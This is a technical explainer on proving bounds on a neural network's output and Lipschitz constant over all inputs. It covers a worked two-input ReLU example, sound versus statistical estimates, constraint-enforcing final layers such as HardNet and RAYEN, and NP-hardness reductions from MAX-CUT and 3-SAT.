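# Bounding a neural network's output over all inputs with tractable approximations

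## What does it mean to bound a network over all inputs?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, into another. Developers usually judge it by running it on test inputs. Bounding a network over all inputs instead means proving a statement that holds for every input in a stated set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. The statement may limit the output itself or how much the output can change when the input changes a little.

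Much of the interest in sensitivity comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a different answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in sensitivity limits, that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance, so a good score on a fixed set of tests is weak evidence against them. A proven limit on sensitivity is stronger evidence. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, and the limit caps how much an alteration of a given size can shrink the margin between the highest score and the next. If the margin is larger than that cap, no alteration of that size changes the answer.

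Control engineers can use bounds on a network's output to show that a machine it steers stays safe. Suppose every state in some box leads to a state in the same box one control step later. A machine that starts in the box is then still there at every later step, and it stays safe as long as the box contains no unsafe state. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) looks for such boxes for finished controllers that a vendor hands to a regulator, and finds one for each of its 45 test systems. The boxes lie in coordinates that a second network learned, because the region a strongly nonlinear system never leaves seldom has straight sides in the original coordinates.

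Some programs apply the same network over and over. For example, some image-restoration methods alternate between fitting the measured data and cleaning up the picture with a trained denoiser, and the user wants the process to settle. *Viscosity Stabilized Plug-and-Play Reconstruction* (2025) builds on the fact that a contractive map, which brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor, has exactly one fixed point. If each pass multiplies the gap between two pictures by at most 0.9, at most about half a percent of the gap remains after fifty passes. With a factor of up to 1.1, the gap can grow about 117-fold over the same number of passes. *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* (2026) lists several convergence theories for such methods, all of which require control of this stretching factor, called the Lipschitz constant.

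### A network small enough to solve by hand

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every coordinate; the last layer usually omits the activation. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Take the network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output

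f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

on the square [−1, 1]², and call it the example network. Its first weight matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), its output weights all equal 1, and it has no biases. The square is its domain, the set of inputs that a bound covers. Other common domains are a ball around a given input and the whole of space.

A norm measures the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm ‖z‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The maximum norm ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute entry, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. The vector (−1, 1) has size √2, 1 and 2 in these norms, so a bound is incomplete without a stated norm. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the spectral norm, its largest singular value. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's Euclidean length. The first weight matrix of the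 example network has spectral norm √3 ≈ 1.73. It maps (1, −1), of length √2, to (1, −1, −2), of length √6, and stretches no vector by a larger factor.

### The output bound and its domain

An output bound is a number B such that ‖f(x)‖ ≤ B for every x in the domain. The smallest such number is the true maximum of ‖f(x)‖, and a short table is enough to find it for the example network. A ReLU network is affine (linear plus a constant) as long as no hidden unit switches between passing and blocking. The lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂ cut the square into six pieces, and f has a simple formula on each.

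| Piece of the square | f(x) on the piece | Gradient | Euclidean norm of the gradient | Largest f on the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0 < x₂ | 2x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 2) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 3 |
| 0 < x₁ < x₂ | 2x₂ | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 0 < x₂ < x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 |
| x₂ < 0 < x₁ | x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ < x₁ < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ < x₂ < 0 | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |

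The maximum is 3, at the corner (−1, 1). Since f is never negative, 3 is also the smallest valid output bound on the square.

The bound fails as soon as inputs leave the square. At (−t, t) the output is 3t, which grows without limit as t increases, so no output bound exists for the whole plane. ReLU networks in general behave this way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that such a network has finitely many affine pieces and that the outer ones extend to infinity. An input moving outward in a fixed direction eventually stays in one of these outer pieces, where the output grows in proportion to the distance unless the slope in that direction is exactly zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that trained networks' predictions become linear along rays from the origin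 almost as soon as the inputs leave the range of the training data.

Hein and Andriushchenko's group proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, the probability a classifier network assigns to its top class tends to 100% as the input moves farther out in almost any direction, even when the input has become meaningless. They note that the theorem needs an unbounded domain, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A bound "for all inputs" therefore needs to specify which set of inputs it covers.

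### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of f over a domain is the largest ratio of output change to input change,

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in the domain.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) allows any norm for the change in output and any norm for the change in input, and calls the constant local when the domain is only part of the space. The ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant in the Euclidean norm is its spectral norm. Because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, its Lipschitz constant is finite even over the whole space, where its output can be unbounded.

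L can be defined by slopes instead of by comparing all pairs of points. The Jacobian of f at x is the matrix of its partial derivatives there; for a network with a single output, it is the gradient. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state that for a differentiable function on a convex domain, L equals the largest gradient norm in the domain. This is because the straight line between any two points stays inside a convex domain, and the output cannot change along that line faster than the steepest slope on it. L is therefore also a maximum over all inputs, so it is hard to compute for the same reason that the output is hard to bound.

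ReLU networks have kinks, where no derivative exists. At a kink, Jordan and Dimakis allowed every weighted average of the Jacobians of the neighbouring affine pieces, and proved that the rule about slopes still holds. The norm of an average is never larger than the largest norm among the Jacobians being averaged, so L is the largest Jacobian norm over the affine pieces. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on computing L exactly, uses this form. Software can still get the slope wrong at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis wrote the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and PyTorch's standard differentiation routine gives its slope at zero as 2.

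The table shows that the example network is steepest in the upper left quarter, where L = √5 ≈ 2.24. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, give a second way to compute L for this kind of network, a sum of terms ReLU(a·x) with all output weights equal to 1. ReLU(t) is the larger of 0 and t, so f(x) is the largest value of s·x, where s ranges over the sums of all subsets of the vectors a. Two inputs at distance d can differ in output by at most d times the length of the longest s. The output changes at that rate from the origin in the direction of the longest s, so L equals its length. Here the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the longest of the eight subset sums is (0, 1) + (−1, 1) = (−1, 2), with length √5. Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of subsets, and finding the longest sum is NP-hard in general.

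### From sensitivity to output

Whoever knows L and a single output value can bound the output everywhere in the domain. Choose a point c and let R be the distance from c to the farthest input. Then

‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(c)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ ‖f(c)‖ + L·R.

With c at the centre of the square, f(c) = 0 and the corners lie at distance √2, so the example network's output is at most √5·√2 = √10 ≈ 3.16, about 5% above the true maximum of 3. The bound is loose because L·R is the increase from climbing at the steepest rate all the way to the farthest point, but the steepest direction is (−1, 2) and the corner lies in the direction (−1, 1). On the full disc of radius √2, the bound would be exact.

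The bound depends on both the centre and the norm. With the centre at c = (−1, 1), where f already equals 3, the farthest corner is 2√2 away and the same formula gives 9.32, which is valid but nearly useless. With the centre at the origin and distances measured in the maximum norm, every corner is at distance 1. Both inputs can then change by 1 at once, so the sensitivity is the sum of the absolute slopes, |−1| + |2| = 3, and the bound is 3·1 = 3, which is the exact maximum.

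Around a single input, the inequality gives the usual robustness guarantee that a perturbation of size at most ε moves the output by at most L·ε. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of models for neural interfaces, describes Lipschitz-based certification in these terms. However, a bound on the output does not imply a bound on sensitivity. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1000.

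### Estimates from below, from above and with a probability of error

Networks of practical size have too many pieces to list in a table, so people estimate the maximum instead. How useful the estimate is depends on whether it is too high or too low. Suppose a tester tries the example network at the centre of the square and at the midpoints of its four sides. The outputs are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the tester's estimate is 2, but the true maximum is 3. Testing more points, or searching for inputs with high outputs, can raise the estimate towards 3 but never above it, because the network attains every tested value. Adversarial training has the same weakness. The developer searches for a damaging perturbation of each training input and trains on the result. As Brau and colleagues note, the search is approximate, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

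A sound method never gives a bound below the true maximum, so it can only err by setting the bound too high. The closer the bound is to the true maximum, the tighter it is. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers whose output ranges from −33 to about 18.9 on a given box. Simple interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit separately, gives a range of −56 to 32, and CROWN, a more careful linear method, gives −42 to 24.3. Both methods are sound here because both ranges contain the true one. If the output must stay below 25, only CROWN's range is a certificate, which is a proof, computed from the network, that the property holds over the region. The interval range leaves the question open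 and doesn't show that the network is unsafe. α,β-CROWN, the verification program that Song and colleagues used, returns "unknown" when the question is left open, and "true" or "false" otherwise.

Statistical methods sit between the two. If a tester draws n inputs uniformly at random from the domain and records the largest output, then with confidence ψ the network's output is at or below that record on at least a fraction R of the domain, provided that n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R. Marzari and colleagues use this rule, which requires no assumptions about the network. For 99% confidence and 99% coverage, it requires 459 points. On the example network, f exceeds 2.6 on exactly 1% of the square, a small triangle at the corner (−1, 1) where it reaches up to 3. With 99% confidence, the largest output among 459 random points will therefore be at least 2.6, but it may miss the higher outputs in the triangle.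 Such rare bad inputs may be tolerable if inputs arrive at random, but not if an opponent looks for them.

The rule also gives no information about how far the missed values exceed the record. To address this, Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies the same theory to a network's approximation error. It notes that even after a large test, the chance that a new input produces a larger error than any seen so far is not negligible. The theory provides estimates of that chance and of the error's upper limit, but only from a sample.

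### Training under a bound

The definitions so far concern a finished network. A developer who wants the bound to hold by the end of training faces a constrained problem: choose the weights and biases θ so as to minimise the training loss, subject to ‖f_θ(x)‖ ≤ B for every x in the domain. That is one constraint for each input, and there are infinitely many inputs. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, write the sensitivity version as

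minimise loss(f_θ) subject to Lip(f_θ) ≤ L*,

where Lip(f_θ) is the Lipschitz constant of the network and L* the largest value the developer will accept. Since nobody has an efficient way to compute Lip(f_θ) for an arbitrary network, they replace it by a surrogate, a quantity L̂(θ) that a computer can evaluate during training:

minimise loss(f_θ) subject to L̂(θ) ≤ L*.

The second problem is a fair substitute for the first only if the family of networks can closely approximate any function that respects the limit, and the surrogate never falls below the true constant. Kuang and colleagues accept that large networks meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet. If the surrogate falls below the true constant, a network can pass the check and still break the limit, as the example network would if the output limit were 2.5 and the check consisted of the five test points above.

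The surrogate should also be tight, because a loose one rules out good networks. For the example network, the product bound, which multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, is √3·√3 = 3. This exceeds a sensitivity limit of L* = 2.5, so the network would be rejected even though its true constant, 2.24, is within the limit. The developer would then have to accept a flatter function, possibly with a higher loss.

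## Can the bound be built into the last layer?

A developer can keep the output within a limit by ending the network with a fixed function whose values all lie within it. The limit then holds whatever the earlier layers compute, so it holds for every input and every setting of the weights, and nobody has to search for the worst input.

Standard networks already contain functions that limit their outputs. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) counts both, along with ReLU, as hard constraints, which are limits that the network's construction enforces. A soft constraint only adds a penalty for violations to the training loss.

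To keep the Euclidean norm of the output at or below B, the last function can be

P(y) = y · min(1, B/‖y‖₂).

P(y) is the projection of y onto the ball of radius B, the point of the ball nearest to y. If the length of y is at most B, P(y) equals y. Otherwise, P(y) has length B and the same direction as y. Computing it takes one norm and one multiplication per forward pass. For a single output that is never negative, P(y) is min(y, B), which is ordinary clipping.

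### Why projection does not add error

A cap changes the network's answers, so it might make them worse. Min and Azizan prove that it doesn't, provided that the permitted outputs form a convex set and the right answer is one of them. Let y be the raw output, p the nearest permitted point and t the right answer. Since the set is convex, it contains the whole segment from p to t. If the angle at p between the directions to y and to t were less than 90 degrees, a small step from p towards t would lead to a permitted point closer to y, and p would not be the nearest. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and

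‖y − t‖² ≥ ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖².

The projected output is never farther from the right answer than the raw output, and it is closer whenever the projection changes the output. A family of networks therefore loses no expressive power, because if a network comes within some distance of a target function that respects the limit, its projected version does too.

The proof fails if the set of permitted outputs isn't convex. For example, if only −1 and 1 are permitted, a raw output of 0.1 is projected to 1. When the right answer is −1, this increases the error from 1.1 to 2. The proof also requires the right answer to be in the permitted set, because a network capped at B can never produce a right answer larger than B.

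In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) apply the idea to a finished controller. They train a ReLU network to imitate a slower controller that is known to be stable, and compute the largest difference between the two. If the difference is small enough, the network keeps the machine's state close to its target. They then project the network's commands onto the permitted ones and argue that this cannot increase the difference, because the original controller issues only permitted commands. However, the triangle argument applies to Euclidean distance, and they measure the difference in the maximum norm or the sum norm. If the permitted commands form a box, the argument still works, because clipping treats each coordinate separately. It can fail when the limits are slanted. For example, suppose the permitted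 commands lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), and the original controller outputs the origin. Projection moves a network command of (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.6), which increases the difference in the maximum norm from 1 to 1.2.

### Limits with other shapes

Few sets defined by several constraints have a formula for the nearest point, so a solver would have to find it again for every input. Several layers avoid the solver by returning a point that satisfies the constraints but may not be the nearest.

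*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) introduces ConstraintNet, whose last layer is built from the corners of the permitted set. A convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, consists of all weighted averages of its corners. The network computes one score per corner, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the corners. The user can supply different corners with each input. In one application, the network locates the eyes and nose in a photograph, and the layer guarantees that the predicted positions lie inside a given box, with the eyes above the nose. In another, the layer keeps a car's acceleration within an interval that a separate calculation has found safe. For an interval from −B to B, the layer is an ordinary squashing function, B·tanh(d/2), where d is the difference between the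 two scores. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the output can approach a corner but not reach it.

ConstraintNet adds little computation when the allowed region has few corners. Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, object that it can have very many. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but 1,048,576 corners. Brosowsky and colleagues avoid this problem for boxes by treating each coordinate separately, which works only if the constraints can be separated by coordinate. They present their applications as illustrations and report no measured comparison with soft penalties.

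Konstantinov and Utkin work from the faces instead, as do Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023) in *RAYEN*. Their layers start from a fixed point p strictly inside the permitted set. The network outputs a direction r, and the layer computes how far it can move along r before it meets a constraint. For a flat face a·y ≤ b, the ray p + αr reaches the face at α = (b − a·p)/(a·r) if it heads towards it. For a quadratic constraint, the layer solves one quadratic equation. The smallest of these values is the limit. RAYEN takes the step that the network outputs and shortens it to end at the boundary if it would go past, while in Konstantinov and Utkin's main version a sigmoid sets the fraction of the available distance to move.

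With n outputs and m constraints, the computation grows as nm for linear constraints and n²m for quadratic ones. Tordesillas and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds of extra time for 1,000 quadratic constraints on 1,000 outputs. They also used the layer on a four-legged robot to keep the joint torques within their limits.

A ray-based layer needs its interior point in advance. If the permitted set changes with the input, the point may have to change too, which Min and Azizan regard as the main obstacle to using such layers for input-dependent constraints. A norm bound avoids this obstacle because zero lies inside the ball for every positive B. The formula y · min(1, B/‖y‖) therefore works for any norm, even if B varies with the input, although for non-Euclidean norms the result may not be the nearest point.

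HardNet, Min and Azizan's own layer, handles constraints of the form bₗ(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ bᵤ(x), where the matrix A and both limits may depend on the input x. It computes

P(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(bₗ − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − bᵤ)].

The two ReLU terms measure how far each constraint is violated, and the pseudoinverse A⁺ converts the required change in Ay into a change in y. Every violated constraint ends exactly at its limit, and the values of the others do not change. For example, if the first output must be at least as large as the second, HardNet turns (3, 5) into (4, 4).

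The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so A can have no more rows than there are outputs. This rules out some simple sets, such as ‖y‖₁ ≤ B on three outputs. That set is an octahedron, whose four pairs of parallel faces need four rows, even though rescaling y is enough to enforce the condition.

HardNet's correction can also increase the error. Suppose the outputs must satisfy y₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ + 10y₂ ≤ 5, and the raw output is (0, 0.1), which violates only the first constraint. HardNet keeps y₁ + 10y₂ at 1 and moves the output to (1, 0). If the correct output is (0, 0), the error rises from 0.1 to 1. Min and Azizan prove that the correction multiplies the error by at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, where the norms are spectral. This bound is enough for their proof that HardNet preserves the network's expressive power, but it is weaker than the guarantee for true projection.

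Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *CAffNet* that HardNet's output can violate the constraints when they are linearly dependent. Their layer accepts any number of linear constraints. When the raw output violates one, the layer goes through small subsets of the constraints and computes, for each subset, a candidate point where those constraints hold with equality. It discards candidates that violate any other constraint and returns the remaining one nearest to the raw output. They prove that at least one candidate always remains. With 20 constraints, there are 1,350 subsets to try for three outputs and more than a million for 20 outputs.

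Solvers remain an option for more general sets. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer that projects onto a convex set by splitting it into two parts that are easier to project onto. *HardNet++* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear constraints with an iterative method, but its proof shows only that the output approaches the permitted set as the steps continue, so the output may still violate the constraints if the method stops early.

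### Measured against soft penalties

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with soft penalties on three tasks. In the first, a network learned a function on the interval [−2, 2] from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, and its output had to avoid forbidden regions. In the second, it learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. In the third, it steered a simulated vehicle past two obstacles.

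In the vehicle task, the safety requirement applies to the vehicle's future positions, but HardNet can limit only the current command. The task therefore uses a control barrier function, which is non-negative only at safe positions. Capping how fast the function may fall keeps it non-negative, and because the vehicle's dynamics are known, this cap is a linear constraint on the command.

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Soft penalty | HardNet | Largest violation, soft penalty | Largest violation, HardNet | Run time, soft penalty | Run time, HardNet |
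|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with forbidden regions | Mean squared error | 2.36 | 0.16 | 3.70 | 0 | 0.15 ms | 0.88 ms |
| Optimisation problems | Objective value | −13.13 | −14.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.37 ms | 6.69 ms |
| Vehicle and obstacles | Cost of the path | 480 | 519 | 6.92 | 0 | 0.22 ms | 2.71 ms |

HardNet removed every violation but took roughly 6 to 18 times as long to run. Its large gain in the first task is probably due in large part to the constraints, which provide information about the function in the parts of the interval without training data. A plain cap on the norm would usually provide much less information. In the vehicle task, the soft penalty's path scored better on the objective because it broke the safety condition, which is stricter than avoiding a collision. HardNet's path scored 8% worse. Zhao and colleagues also report no violations for CAffNet, with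 a mean squared error 73% below that of a network with soft constraints.

### When the cap blocks learning

Training changes the weights according to the slope of the loss, and a cap can make that slope zero. At the corner (−1, 1) the example network outputs 3, which a cap of 2 reduces to 2. If the correct value there is 1, the output is still too high, but a small change in the weights leaves it at 2, so this training point doesn't contribute to the weight update. With several outputs, projecting a raw output from outside a ball onto it removes only part of the slope, because small changes along the direction of the raw output have no effect but perpendicular changes still move the result.

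Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, attribute the problem to projection sending many raw outputs to the same point. Their alternative first cuts the ray off at the boundary, as RAYEN does, and then pulls the result inwards by a factor that rises towards 1 as the raw output moves away from the interior point. Different raw outputs then always give different final outputs. The slope still shrinks towards zero far outside the permitted set, but the signal fades instead of vanishing at the boundary. However, the output never quite reaches the boundary. The layer also moves outputs that were already permitted, so it has to be in place during training.

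In a portfolio test that capped the share of each asset, the new layer achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.70, against 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for orthogonal projection, which maps each raw output to the nearest allowed point. In a ride-sharing test, orthogonal projection met 72% of demand, while the new layer, RAYEN and HardNet all met 84%. RAYEN, like orthogonal projection, sends many raw outputs to one point, so that property alone cannot explain orthogonal projection's poor result.

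### What the cap leaves open

Capping the example network at 2 gives g(x) = min(f(x), 2). The cap changes the output only in a triangle at the corner (−1, 1), which covers one sixteenth of the square. The smallest valid output bound falls from 3 to 2, and the new bound also holds on the whole plane, where f has no bound.

The Lipschitz constant, however, is still √5. Near the origin in the upper left quarter, f is below 2, so g keeps the gradient (−1, 2). Lowering the cap would not help, because any positive cap B is inactive close enough to the origin. Replacing the cap with 2·tanh(f/2) also leaves the constant at √5, because the slope of this function with respect to f is 1 at f = 0. The cap does ensure that no two outputs of g differ by more than 2, but for inputs closer together than 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, the Lipschitz constant already gives a smaller limit. The cap therefore adds no protection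 against the small alterations used in adversarial examples.

Projection onto a convex set never increases the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, but HardNet's correction can. In the example with two constraints above, the correction maps the raw outputs (0, 0.1) and (0, 0), which are 0.1 apart, to points that are 1 apart.

A final layer handles one output at a time, but sensitivity depends on the outputs at two inputs. Limits on an average over the whole domain pose the same difficulty. The mean of g² over the square is about 1.07, but the cap of 2 guarantees only that it is at most 4. To guarantee a mean of at most 1 by capping alone, the developer would have to lower the cap to 1, which would exclude many functions that meet the requirement.

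Building the bound into the last layer is enough when the requirement limits the output at each input separately and the permitted set has a usable description and contains the correct outputs. Typical cases are torque limits, probabilities and budget shares. If the requirement limits how the output changes between inputs, the developer needs layers with bounded sensitivity throughout the network, or a certificate for the relevant region. An inspector who has to assess a finished network without changing it cannot add such a layer, and has to bound the maximum of the original function.

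## Why is the exact bound hard to compute?

Listing the affine pieces of the example network was enough to find its largest output and its steepest slope. The same procedure gives the right answer for every ReLU network, but a network can have far too many pieces for any computer to list.

### Counting the pieces

A ReLU is on when it passes its input along and off when it outputs zero. Each affine piece has its own activation pattern, the list of units that are on. Three hidden units allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but only six occur in the example network. For instance, no input switches on the second unit alone, because that would require x₂ > 0, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, which can't all hold.

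The number of inputs limits how many patterns can occur. For one hidden layer of n units without biases and d inputs, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana give the maximum as

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Three units and two inputs give 2·(1 + 2) = 6, as in the example network. Thirty units give at most 60 pieces with two inputs, 55,682 with five and about 33 million with ten. With thirty inputs, all 2³⁰ patterns can occur, which is more than a billion.

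Each further layer can cut every existing piece again. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, show how quickly this adds up even with a single input. Their building block is the tent function

g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1),

which climbs from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying g to its own output folds the interval again, and n folds produce 2ⁿ pieces with slopes of ±2ⁿ. Twenty layers of two units each therefore give more than a million pieces.

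*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the listing procedure for any depth. The procedure goes through the network layer by layer and splits each piece wherever a unit of the next layer switches. It then finds the maximum on each final piece by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear inequalities. Solving a linear program takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With h hidden layers of n units, the procedure takes about n^(hd) such steps.

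A cleverer algorithm might find the steepest piece without checking the others, so the problem isn't necessarily hard just because there are a huge number of pieces. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on what it has to compute, and even on the choice of norm.

### The longest sum of any subset

The difficulty is easiest to see in networks of the form f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x), such as the example network. On each piece, the gradient is the sum of the vectors aᵢ whose units are on. Some subsets of the vectors match no piece, but their sums are never longer than the longest gradient. The Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is therefore the length of the longest sum of any subset of a₁, …, aₙ.

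| Units that are on | Sum of their vectors | Length | Piece with this gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | x₂ < x₁ < 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | x₂ < 0 < x₁ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | no such piece |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | x₁ < x₂ < 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 < x₂ < x₁ |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | no such piece |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | x₁ < 0 < x₂ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 < x₁ < x₂ |

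A fourth unit, ReLU(−x₁), adds the vector (−1, 0) and doubles the number of subsets to 16. The longest sum changes from (−1, 2) to (−2, 2), which has length 2.83. With 300 units, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets.

Building the best subset one vector at a time can fail. With the numbers 2 and −1.5, the best subset is 2 alone. If a second −1.5 is added, the best subset leaves out the 2 and contains both negative numbers, because their sum, −3, is larger in magnitude.

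The identity requires positive output weights. It fails for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a slope of 1 everywhere. Each unit contributes a slope of 1 when it is on, and adding both contributions gives 2, but the two units are never on together. When some output weights are negative, an exact algorithm also has to determine which on/off patterns occur.

The difficulty also depends on the norm. If the sum norm ‖·‖₁ measures the change in input, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute entry of any subset sum. We can find it by adding the positive and negative entries separately in each coordinate and keeping the total with the largest absolute value. In the example network, the second coordinate's entries, 0, 1 and 1, give the largest total, so the constant is 2. This takes only two additions per unit and input, even though the number of subsets is the same. The shortcut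 doesn't work for Euclidean length, which combines all coordinates, because a vector that lengthens the sum in one coordinate may shorten it in another.

### Turning puzzles into networks

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it quickly, which is called a reduction.

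MAX-CUT is the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A network can encode this problem with one input for each link and one hidden unit for each node. Each node's weight vector has an entry of 1 or −1 for each link that touches the node and 0 for every other link, with opposite signs at the two ends of a link. When the vectors of any group of nodes are added, a link with both ends in the group contributes 1 − 1 = 0, a link with no end in the group contributes 0, and a link with one end in the group contributes 1 or −1. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of links that leave the group, and the squared Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three links, so the constant is √2.

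Li and colleagues use the same calculation for the optimisation problems that some controllers solve at every time step. They also cite Håstad's theorem that approximating the largest cut to within a factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. For the sum-of-ReLUs network, this means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant to within about 3%, unless P = NP.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. They reduced the problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube to this one. Their network has output weights of 1, and the on/off states of its units correspond to the cube's corners.

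A reduction from logic covers bounds on the output. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes a formula true. The formula is a series of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". In *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017), Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko turn such a formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. All its parts are copies of a narrow bump,

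b(t) = [ReLU(t + ε) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − ε)]/ε, with ε < 0.5,

which equals 1 at t = 0 and falls to 0 at distance ε on either side. The network has three hidden layers:

1. The first layer computes b(x − 1) for each plain variable x and b(x) for each negated one. The result is 1 if the input makes that part of the clause true, and 0 if the input is closer to the opposite value.
2. The second layer adds up the three results in each clause and places bumps at the totals 1, 2 and 3. A clause with at least one true part gives 1, and a clause with none gives 0.
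3. The third layer adds up the clause values and places a single bump at the number of clauses, so the output is 1 only when every clause is true.

For the formula "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)", both clauses give 1 at the input (1, 0, 0), so the total is 2 and the output is 1. At (1, 1, 0), only the first clause gives 1, so the total is 1 and the output is 0.

If the formula has a solution, the network outputs 1 at that solution and stays positive nearby. If it has none, the network outputs 0 at every input, including inputs between 0 and 1. This is because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives values that make at least one clause false, and that clause's bumps are also zero at the original input. The total is then at least 1 less than the number of clauses, where the last bump is zero.

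The smallest valid output bound is therefore 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it has none. Anyone who could compute that bound quickly, or even estimate it with an error below one half, could solve 3-SAT quickly. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses needs a network with fewer than 11,000 hidden units, but it has 2³⁰⁰ possible solutions to rule out.

Rannen Triki and colleagues conclude more broadly that computing any function norm exactly is NP-hard, because every such norm is zero only for the zero function. A function norm measures the size of a whole function, for instance by its largest value or its root mean square. Random sampling can still estimate an average, but it is a poor way to find the maximum output of these networks. If a formula with 30 variables has exactly one solution, the output is positive on less than a billionth of the unit cube.

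Later work proves hardness for networks with fewer layers. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) shows that deciding whether a network's integral is zero is as hard as satisfiability, even with only two hidden layers. Froese and colleagues report that with one hidden layer, a computer can check in polynomial time whether the function is zero everywhere. Deciding whether its output is ever positive, however, is already NP-hard.

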